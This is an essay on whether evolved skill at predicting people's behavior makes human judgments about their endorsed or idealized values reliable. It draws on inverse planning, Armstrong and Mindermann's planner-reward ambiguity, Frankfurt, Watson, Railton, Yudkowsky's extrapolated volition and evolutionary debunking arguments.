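# Predicting what people will do and knowing what they would endorse

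## Reading wants from behavior, and the appeal to evolution

Theory of mind, which psychologists and philosophers also call mindreading, is the capacity to explain and predict what others do by ascribing to them mental states such as beliefs and wants. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. Suppose Alice leaves her office for a vegetarian café, and the shortest way there leads past a donut store. A colleague who knows her habits bets that she will end up in the donut store, and she does. The colleague concludes that donuts are what Alice really wants for lunch. The prediction was correct, but the colleague misjudged her values, because Alice regrets these stops and would stand by the café if she thought the matter over.

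Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used Alice's walk to study how a machine might learn what people value. They also mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. In both cases, a want that steers what someone does (an act-guiding want) differs from a value the person would stand by after reflection (an endorsed value).

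People seldom doubt their readings of one another, and one defense of this confidence appeals to evolution. It holds that people who could predict what their neighbors would do next had an advantage, so natural selection improved this ability, and its good record is reason to trust it. The argument is plausible for predictions, but it is much less clear whether it holds for judgments about the values people endorse. This matters in practice because some researchers want AI systems to learn human preferences from behavior with the help of the assumptions people use.

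### From acts to goals

Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describes theory of mind as a conception of others' mental states, of how these relate to the world and of what they cause. The Bayesian account turns this conception into a calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just finished an errand, such as posting a letter. All three stories fit what she did. To choose among them, an observer needs a model of how people plan, and then has to run that model backwards:

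$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last factor is the prior, the probability that the observer gives to a goal before seeing any movement. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would act in this way. To compute it, the observer assumes that people mostly take efficient routes to their goals, with some noise. Prediction is a second step, which averages over the goals that are still in play:

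$$P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{goal}) \, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions})$$

(The second formula leaves out the environment because it stays fixed here.) If two goals lead to the same next action, how the observer divides the probability between them doesn't affect the prediction.

To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of small circles moving through mazes toward one of three marked goals. The animations paused along the way so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. Their ratings closely matched the model's, even in detail. For example, when the circle went around a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to goal B, participants lowered their ratings of B early, since a circle heading for B would have used the gap. The best-fitting version of the model allowed goals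 to change occasionally. These results are evidence about how people reason, but little evidence that they reason correctly about values, because the circles had no values. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to joint inference about what an actor believes, wants and sees.

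Alice's lunch needs a richer model of planning, because she does not take an efficient route to what she values. It helps to split the explanation of her behavior into two parts. The reward is what she is after, written as a number for each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns the reward into action, with all its biases and blind spots. The observer now has to infer both at once:

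$$P(\text{planner}, \text{reward} \mid \text{behavior}) \propto P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{planner}, \text{reward}) \, P(\text{planner}, \text{reward})$$

Evans and colleagues let the planner include false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome at delay $d$ by a factor such as $1/(1+d)$. Someone who discounts this way takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, yet prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. A "naive" discounter does not foresee that this later preference will reverse when day 30 arrives. From Alice's single walk, the program infers that she either acts very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut store, since she set out for it, but not enough more for her to resist the donut store when she came close to it.

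Human judges reason similarly and also rely on their priors. Among 120 participants, those who judged this walk had already seen signs that Alice preferred the café, and they rated temptation the best explanation. Another 31 people, who saw the walk without that history, more often supposed that Alice did not know of a nearer donut store or simply liked the farther one better. In a third experiment, 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54 percent inferred a preference for the café. Although that is close to an even split, it is evidence against the idea that people simply equate what someone chooses most with what that person values most.

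The researchers measured their program against human judges, assuming that people are experts at reading preferences in simple, familiar settings. They made finding an alternative standard a priority for later work. The method is still in use. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences of language models in repeated games, together with their lapses, their tendency to repeat themselves and how far ahead they plan. In each of these studies, the researchers decide in advance which kinds of planner are possible.

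### What behavior leaves open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what happens without such a decision. It assumes an observer who knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing more by watching. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward $R$. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and a pair is compatible with the evidence if $p(R) = \pi$.

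Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The proof takes one line. Let the planner return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Suppose that Alice's only passion is traffic noise: there is a planner that turns this passion into exactly the walk she took. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward at all. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward is

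$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p) \, P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see in this an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without a further premise.

In practice, the loss can be large. Regret is the gap between the best result possible under a reward and the result a policy obtains. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, the paper notes that whatever an assistant does without knowing the true reward, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

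Economists and computer scientists already knew a milder version of the problem, which arises even when the observer knows the planner. Suppose that a person plans well apart from some noise of a known form. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior then fixes the reward only up to changes of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

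where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation, $\gamma$ the discount on the future and $\Phi$ any bounded function of situations. Roughly, each street corner pays Alice a bonus when she arrives and takes it back when she leaves. Her best route stays the same, so the route cannot reveal the bonuses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to a possible remedy for this kind of ambiguity: put people in different environments and see how their behavior changes. Against the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, more environments need not help, since their observer already knows what the person would do in all of them.

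### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give this preference its most general form, measuring a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then construct compatible planner-reward pairs that are very simple and plainly wrong. Here $p$ and $R$ stand for the planner and reward that a sensible human judge would assign to Alice.

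| Pair | Planner | Reward | Alice's lunch on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | Human, open to temptation | Café above donuts | She wants the café and gives in on the way |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Greedy: takes the act with the highest immediate reward, which under this particular reward is also the fully rational choice | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly this walk, donut stop included |
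| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Indifferent: returns the same policy for any reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and walks as she walks |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes every step and always picks the worst one |
| $(-p, -R)$ | The human planner, reversed | Donuts above café | She wants to avoid the café, and her planning turns each want into its opposite |

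The three pairs in the middle rows are within a small constant of the minimum complexity. For any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward is a trivial operation that yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer who has the policy can build each of the three pairs from it with a few more lines of code. The last row follows from the definition of the reversed planner, which treats each reward as its negative, $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the reversed pair fits perfectly. It is also about as complex as the sensible pair.

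These results hold for "reasonable" programming languages, in which the few operations involved are short to write. Someone could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single symbol, but they would already have to know the answer. Counting running time as well as program length does not make the razor work, although for some of the pairs the proof then needs an extra assumption.

The conclusion that the razor favors the wrong pairs over the sensible one requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the minimum, which the paper conjectures but does not prove. The arguments for it are qualitative. A sensible pair must contain exact facts about bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the pair would have to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for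 chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. And nobody has found a simple recipe for extracting preferences from behavior, despite a very long search.

These considerations show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture also needs it to be more complex than the alternatives. Human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that generates Alice's policy might happen to use her actual wants and weaknesses, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as any. Armstrong's restatement in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* partly closes this gap, since biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does, and the extra information has to come from somewhere else. The restatement still assumes that no short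 program can derive the biases from the policy, and the evidence for that is mostly that nobody has found one.

The reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, which makes it the stronger half of the case. One could reply that every science has such twins, since a physicist can always insert two changes into a theory that cancel each other out. Armstrong deals with rival physical theories of this kind in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Because they make the same predictions, it hardly matters in practice which of them a physicist uses. With preferences it matters a great deal, because an assistant that serves $R$ and one that serves $-R$ will do opposite things for Alice. Further observation cannot help, because the likelihoods are equal and cancel:

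$$\frac{P(p, R \mid \pi)}{P(-p, -R \mid \pi)} = \frac{P(p, R)}{P(-p, -R)}$$

Whatever odds the observer gave to the two readings at the start are the odds at the end.

### Armstrong's reply to his own result

Yet people infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these priors normative assumptions because the priors determine which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

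Armstrong later raised the everyday objection to his own argument in its strongest form. One person, H, watches another, K, and estimates what K wants. K often confirms the estimate, and H can use it to predict what K will do next, so H seems to have done what the theorem rules out.

His answer is a sketch of mental machinery. Humans have, roughly, an empathy module E, which estimates the preferences of others, and a prediction module P, which takes the output of E and forecasts behavior. Evolution is lazy, in his phrase, and the modules differ little from person to person. Write $h_K$ for K's behavior in typical circumstances and $\check{h}_K$ for the same history from the inside, with K's own deliberations included. Then for H, for any other observer J, and for K:

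$$E_H(h_K) \approx E_J(h_K) \approx E_K(\check{h}_K)$$

Two observers reach similar verdicts about K, and K reaches a similar one by applying the same sort of module inward, which explains K's confirmations. The predictions succeed because E and P evolved together, so P works well with what E supplies.

Armstrong had made a similar case in early 2019, in *Humans interpreting humans*, with examples few people would dispute. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you, and a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He states outright the normative assumption that if one human models another, the model is informative about the other's preferences and rationality. This requires only that the model be informative, so it can still be wrong about a good deal.

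He claims only that, given E, a human can estimate another's preferences from behavior and, given P, can use that estimate to predict. He holds that the theorem and the everyday objection to it are both correct, because the objection relies on assumptions that the theorem leaves out. He does not independently prove that E is accurate. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, he separates the two tasks, saying that people take the "preference stance" toward others to find out what they prefer, not to predict them better.

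Armstrong also admits that the modules work well only in typical situations, and he expects them to fail for people who have altered their own minds, for AI systems and for mergers of the two. "Typical" is broad enough here to include the aliens of *Star Trek*, who are mostly exaggerated humans. The modules also vary somewhat between individuals and cultures. Armstrong cites work by Joan Miller in which Americans tended to explain an act by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances. He thinks intuition is a good guide when people judge other people, but he considers the negative result more relevant to designing a powerful AI that could transform the human world. It is unsettled how many assumptions such a system would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a pessimistic scenario and an optimistic one, in which few assumptions are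 necessary and people can convey them by labeling some examples.

The agreement between H and J is weak evidence by itself, because two copies of one mechanism would agree whether or not the mechanism was right. K's confirmation is better evidence because K can draw on the inner history, although K interprets it with the same kind of module. The modules' errors would show most plainly in failed predictions, so the appeal to evolution relies on predictive success. But the colleague who correctly bet that Alice would go to the donut store could have made the same prediction by assuming that she values the café and gives in. Does P's success give us reason to trust E's output about the values a person would endorse?

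## What it means for someone to endorse a value

Whether success at prediction supports judgments about endorsed values depends on what those judgments attribute to a person. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) pointed out that we learn little from being told only that someone wants to do something. This can be true even if the person feels nothing at the prospect, believes he does not want to do it, or would rather die than do it. An observer who reports what a smoker wants could mean at least four things, and different evidence counts against each.

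Take Nora, who smokes fifteen cigarettes a day and says that she wants to quit.

| What the observer ascribes | The claim about Nora | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act-guiding want | A desire for nicotine takes her outside at eleven | She stays in whenever the colleague she smokes with is away |
| Avowed value | She says that she wants to quit | She never said it, or she was quoting her doctor |
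| Endorsed value | She would stand by quitting if she thought it over with what she now knows | She thinks it over, calm and alone, and decides that smoking is worth it |
| Idealized value | She would want herself to quit if she knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly | Nothing she does could settle it, though a change of mind as she learns more would be indirect evidence |

An observer can easily test for the act-guiding want by changing Nora's circumstances one at a time and seeing whether she still goes outside. These tests rely on ordinary assumptions about planning. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that without such assumptions, behavior rules out no reward. An observer can learn what Nora avows, sincerely or not, from a record of her words, but can't tell from that record whether she means it, since she may say it to please her doctor.

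Nora's endorsed value is what she would stand by if she reflected. She does sometimes reflect, so this could be tested, even if it never is. Her idealized value depends on conditions, such as full information, that never fully occur. Suppose she has an undetected heart defect that will kill her within the year. With full information, she might prefer to spend that year smoking rather than in withdrawal. But she doesn't know about the defect and stands by quitting, so her endorsed and idealized values would differ.

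### Desires about desires

Frankfurt begins with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have some first-order desire. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act, which is close to an act-guiding want. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

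Wanting to want something is not enough to count as endorsing it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving so he can understand them better. He wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he may even make sure he can't.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical condition and all give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may reason well about how to get the drug and may feel a competing desire to abstain, but he does not care which desire he acts on.

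An observer who recorded only when each man took the drug could not tell the unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton apart. They differ in what they do about the craving itself. If someone offered them a pill that ended the addiction, the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton might do either, depending on which desire was stronger then. A single offer would therefore not always distinguish him from the others, but repeated offers would do better because his answer would vary with his cravings.

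If Nora would take the pill whenever someone offered it, she has something like the unwilling addict's second-order volition, but that is still less than an endorsed value. Frankfurt says that people can form these volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and that the volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. He adds that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as easily as about any others. Nora might wish her craving away because a new partner dislikes the smell, and might drop the wish after ten minutes of thought.

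### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked Frankfurt why a desire should have special authority just because its object is another desire. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins. Her second-order desires would then only add to the number of competitors. Frankfurt had seen the threat of a regress, and he answered that once someone commits decisively to one desire, no further question remains at any higher level. Watson found this arbitrary. He argued that if commitment gives a desire its authority, its level does not, and that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Nora can ask whether quitting is worth it without asking which of her desires should win, and her answer can then lead her to wish her craving away.

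Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring by where the motivation comes from. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees no value in doing this, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire but desire it out of proportion to its value. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. He admits that the idea that most people have worked out such a conception is something of a fiction, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

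Of the philosophical accounts, this one comes closest to what an observer means by saying that Nora endorses quitting. (Frankfurt and Watson both try to explain how one desire can be more truly a person's own than another, an idea that also appears in lay beliefs about the true self.) It also shows why the observer can easily be wrong. A desire can color a person's judgment while it lasts, so Nora, about to light a cigarette, may sincerely call smoking one of the real pleasures of life and reject the thought an hour later. Guilt isn't a reliable sign of what she values either. Watson describes someone whose upbringing has left an aversion to divorce that persists even though the person no longer sees any reason to stay married. Nora's guilt could likewise come from a strict upbringing, even if she now thinks smoking is perfectly defensible.

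Watson concedes that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting in terms of behavior, because to value something is partly to want it. He also thinks that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in suitable circumstances, that would be evidence against the claim that the person held it.

A failure to act on a value is not conclusive evidence that someone lacks it. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker, who listed tiredness, illness, apathy and despair among the states in which people may see all the good to be won and lack the will to pursue it. Smith concludes that people who judge an act desirable either have some motivation to do it or are to that extent irrational. Nora may still hold the value even if she stopped trying after nine failed attempts. An observer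 who treats the lack of a tenth attempt as proof that she doesn't hold it is assuming that despair is not the explanation.

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu warn against the opposite mistake. According to Stephen Kershnar's summary on the University at Buffalo seminar page *Savulescu and Foddy*, they regard addictive desires as simply strong, regular appetites. They hold that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. Nora may just be saying what smokers have learned to say to people who disapprove. That is a good reason to be cautious about any single remark of hers, but a weaker one if she keeps trying to quit in private, despite some hardship.

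### What a person would value

Frankfurt and Watson describe attitudes that people actually have, while David Lewis asks what attitudes they would have under better conditions. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), his paper from the 1989 symposium, starts from the scheme that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To turn this scheme into a theory, one must specify what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains, Lewis followed Frankfurt in taking valuing to be desiring to desire, which leaves him open to Watson's objection. He called the ideal condition full imaginative acquaintance.

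For Nora, this means imagining vividly and accurately what her life would be like without cigarettes, including the third week. Knowing the mortality tables would not be enough. An observer may need to imagine that life just as well. Watson writes that, to someone who has never craved tobacco, nothing could be harder to understand than ending a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. A lifelong non-smoker may therefore be badly placed to judge what Nora would be giving up.

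Lewis thought that values could not differ from what we are disposed to value. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) gives the counterexample of a person who cares about having spotless surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. She concludes that Lewis has not shown that his theory captures the ordinary concept of value, though it might serve as a reform of that concept.

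Svavarsdóttir also distinguishes two reasons for asking what is valuable: to get the right answer, and to go through the thinking and feeling oneself. People who only want the answer should welcome an oracle who supplies it. For people with the second reason, the oracle spoils the inquiry, much as naming the killer on the first page spoils a thriller. If Nora has the second reason, a friend who correctly predicts her verdict knows something about her, but has not done for her what her own reflection would do.

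### Full information

Peter Railton and Michael Smith idealize further. Full-information accounts, in the summary that Norlin (1995) gave when reviewing one of their critics, say roughly that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped her situation and the ways her life might go. She has to grasp them imaginatively as well as intellectually. Railton, in *Facts and Values*, and *Moral Realism* (both 1986), also requires freedom from errors of reasoning. He asks what this improved self, $A^+$, would want the actual person, $A$, to want in the actual circumstances $C$:

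$$x \text{ is good for } A \text{ in } C \iff A^+ \text{ would want } A \text{ to want } x \text{ in } C$$

His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The formula uses "want" twice because the two Lonnies are in different positions. The informed Lonnie does not need advice about dehydration, but he can have a view about what the actual Lonnie should want.

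In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argues that what people have reason to do is what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. This need not be the same as what is good for them. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires coherent. Smith expects that fully rational people would all want the same things done in any given situation.

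In *Internal Reasons* (1995), Smith borrowed Watson's squash player to show that the ideal self should be an adviser, not an example. After losing a match, a fully rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual player is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so the right advice for him is to leave the court. Likewise, an ideal Nora could carry a friend's cigarettes in her bag all day without harm, but she would advise the actual Nora not to.

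These accounts let an observer say that Nora is wrong about her own good, even after she has thought hard about it. But they also make the attribution much harder to check, because the observer would have to know what an improved Nora would want and can observe only the actual Nora, who smokes.

### Extrapolation without a fixed limit

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what an extremely powerful AI should do, takes idealization about as far as it can go. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred has decided on A, but his volition is for B. Most people would agree at once that he "wants box B", without noticing that they have imagined what a better-informed Fred would choose.

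The same step can lead much further. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who does not hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. His full proposal is that the AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, adds the conditions that people know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.

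Yudkowsky offers some rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

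Nora's endorsed values lie at short distance, because she could reach them herself with what she already knows, while her idealized values may lie at any distance. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life we should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we do it too unreliably and our evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good" is too strong. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, at least between human beings. Yudkowsky offers this as a warning and does not measure how unreliable people are.

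### Is there a place to stand?

The philosophers Connie Rosati, David Sobel and J. David Velleman doubt that full information yields a definite and authoritative answer. The ideal self may be unable to appreciate everything it has to from a single point of view. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel asks how someone could learn what every possible life is like from the inside. If she lives them one after another, she will remember the earlier lives during the later ones, and some lives depend on not having such memories. For example, an Amish person who has known no other way of living has an experience that a well-traveled visitor cannot have. Sobel considers letting her forget each life before she begins the next and then restoring all the memories at once, but he sees no reason to trust the desires she would have after such a shock.

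Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that how a life strikes someone depends on that person's character and capacities, and that the traits that let a person appreciate one life can make it harder to appreciate another. On this view, a being that could appreciate every life might have no character definite enough to base a choice on.

Lewis has a partial answer, because he does not require everything to be imagined at once. Different goods can have different conditions of full imaginative acquaintance, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he thought it might be impossible to imagine several values properly together. Nora can get to know a life without cigarettes on one occasion and the companionship of the smokers' doorway on another. This shows that each is a value for her, but not which matters more, because comparing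 them seems to require appreciating both at once. Lewis could accept this, since he believed in a plurality of values that do not add up to one overall score, but it would be harder to accept for an adviser who has to tell Nora what to do.

A more modest account could require only information relevant to the choice. That makes the objection much less serious for Nora, who did not smoke until she was nineteen and so has some experience of life both with and without smoking. It remains serious for anyone who wants an idealized ranking of every life she could lead.

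### The order of reflection

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, the outcome might depend on how it learned them. Velleman made a similar point in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), replying to Richard Brandt's proposal that rational desires are those that survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Velleman argued that the same facts can be vividly represented in many ways, which can move people differently. Nora could learn about lung disease from a photograph, a table of survival rates or an afternoon with a widower. She may read the table as a list of deaths if she has already met the widower, or think of his wife as an unlucky exception if she saw the table first.

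The natural reply is to count as idealized only what Nora would want after every reasonable course of reflection. If she would favor quitting whatever the order, the order doesn't matter. If her verdict varies, there is no fact about what she would want on full information, and defenders of the account should say so. Yudkowsky's notion of spread is similar, in that the AI is supposed to hold back rather than guess where an extrapolation gives no predictable result. The drawback is that many interesting questions about a person's idealized values may have no answer.

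Someone could instead say that the best order is the one that lets Nora see what is really worthwhile. But her informed desires would then depend on what is worthwhile rather than determine it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a view of this kind, James Griffin's, on which it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. A theory that explains a person's good by her desires cannot use such a view to choose among the orders.

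Endorsed values can have this problem too. On a quiet Sunday, Nora's verdict may depend on whether she thinks first of her lungs or her friends. Here, though, an observer can ask her again on another Sunday. If her answers keep changing, the observer should conclude that she does not yet endorse either side.

### The stranger as adviser

The last objection is that even if the ideal self exists and gives a clear verdict, the actual person may have no reason to care about it. Norlin reports Rosati's premise that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who has lived a thousand lives may have lost interest in most of what matters to Nora. Sobel adds that the ideal self might see the actual person's life as most people would see their own life after severe brain damage, and might prefer that it end.

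The advisory form of Railton's and Smith's accounts helps somewhat, because what matters is what the ideal self would want for someone in Nora's position, not what it would want for itself. But the adviser may still be unsympathetic, and if we stipulated that it was sympathetic, we would have to decide how much.

In a thesis on the dispute, Beaulieu (1997) responds to Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. He counts personal ideals among those motivations. If Nora already hopes to become someone who is not ruled by cravings, her ideal self can start from that hope, and its advice will be less foreign to her. This seems right for ideals she already has, but it does little for those she has not yet conceived and would acquire only through idealization.

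Another remedy gives the actual person some say over the process. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposed that idealization must take place under conditions whose verdict the person would care about in ordinary favorable circumstances. Yudkowsky similarly wants the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish. He also gives less weight to distant results, and reduces their weight faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". If unimaginably different future selves prized cheesecake for reasons no one today could follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fair reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes. These restrictions make idealized values more recognizable by bringing them closer to endorsed ones. But the closer they are, the less the account can be used to show that Nora is mistaken about her own good.

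### Where each kind of value can show

An observer may see some of Nora's endorsed values in what she does. She buys nicotine patches, throws away a half-full pack and asks the man at the corner shop not to sell her cigarettes. These attempts to quit may fail, and she may despair and stop making them, but the circumstances that prompt them do occur, such as an evening without craving, a price rise or a free course at the clinic.

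No one has full information, so an idealized value affects what a person does only if something else leads them to act on it. The value may coincide with one they endorse, or experience may lead them to it, as Railton explains with the example of Lonnie, who is dehydrated but doesn't know it. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids and soon feels better, he may come to want them without ever learning about dehydration. Railton thinks that people's wants often move toward their interests in this way. This works best when the benefit comes quickly and the person can feel it. Smoking does most of its damage decades later, and experience never reveals some of the facts that would change a person's mind.

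In the version of the case where Nora has an undetected heart defect, her fully informed self would tell her to enjoy her cigarettes, but she keeps trying to quit until she dies. One observer believes her idealized value is to quit, and another believes it is to smoke. At least one of them is wrong, unless, as some philosophers hold, interpretation itself helps determine what people value. But if the observers agree about her habits, her words and what she would say on a quiet Sunday, they will always make the same predictions about her.

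## Why success at prediction might not make value attributions reliable

If observers can disagree about Nora's values and still make the same predictions, anyone who appeals to evolution has to show that our ancestors' success at predicting one another also made people good judges of what others value.

A way of judging is reliable if it mostly yields true judgments. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the judgments people make with 80 percent confidence turn out true. A friend who is right about nine people in ten but always feels certain is reliable but overconfident. A friend who answers "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question may be well calibrated but unhelpful. Both properties vary with the subject, so someone might be well calibrated about whether a neighbor will gamble tonight but bad at judging whether the neighbor,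 on reflection, approves of gambling.

### How a belief's origin can undermine it

People appeal to evolution to undermine beliefs as well as to support them. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the undermining arguments a common form:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process, meaning one that does not track the truth.
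- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

A coin flip is the clearest example of an off-track process. Someone who remembers choosing a belief by flipping a coin should not keep it. The belief may still be true, though, and remembering the flip is not evidence for the opposite belief.

The causal premise requires more than an irrelevant cause, because irrelevant causes play some part in every belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane requires the off-track cause to leave no room for anything that would track the truth. He discusses a speculation that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the debunking would fail if the disease only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or if he later found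 good reasons for the belief and kept it because of them.

Kahane mainly discusses beliefs about what is valuable, and he points out that debunking them presupposes objectivism, the view that facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Without such facts, there is nothing that evaluative beliefs could fail to match. Debunking attributions of values does not require objectivism, because "Ana endorses saving" is a claim about Ana and can be false even if nothing is objectively worth doing.

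Reaching Kahane's conclusion about such attributions would require showing that neither selection nor anything else made them track the truth. Showing this only for selection would remove one reason to trust them and leave any others in place.

### The Milvian bridge

A defender of a kind of belief can reject the epistemic premise and argue that evolution does track the truth about that subject. Griffiths and Wilkins, in *When do evolutionary explanations of belief debunk belief?* (2010), call a connection between truth and evolutionary success a Milvian bridge. The name comes from the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, which Constantine won, according to tradition, because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths say more carefully that the facts in a domain must be related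 to the success of beliefs about them in a way that makes it reasonable to accept, and act on, the beliefs our evolved faculties produce.

Wilkins and Griffiths argue that everyday beliefs, such as the belief that there are other human bodies nearby, have a bridge of this kind. A common objection is that selection favors whatever increases reproduction, whether or not it produces true beliefs. They think this treats a means and its end as alternatives. Some frogs, for example, signal to each other by waving a foot. Biologists can ask whether selection favored the wave because it is quiet or because other frogs can detect it beside a noisy stream, and the evidence supports the second explanation. But it would make no sense to ask whether selection favored the wave for working beside streams or for increasing fitness, since working beside streams is how it increased fitness. Forming true beliefs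 may increase fitness in the same way. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, and Wilkins and Griffiths find it hard to see what could justify using that much if not getting things right.

They expect well-adapted organisms to get "as much relevant truth as they can afford" and to tolerate the errors that come with it. The word "relevant" matters most for judgments about values. In this sense, a truth about Ana's values is relevant to an observer only if the observer's success depends on getting it right.

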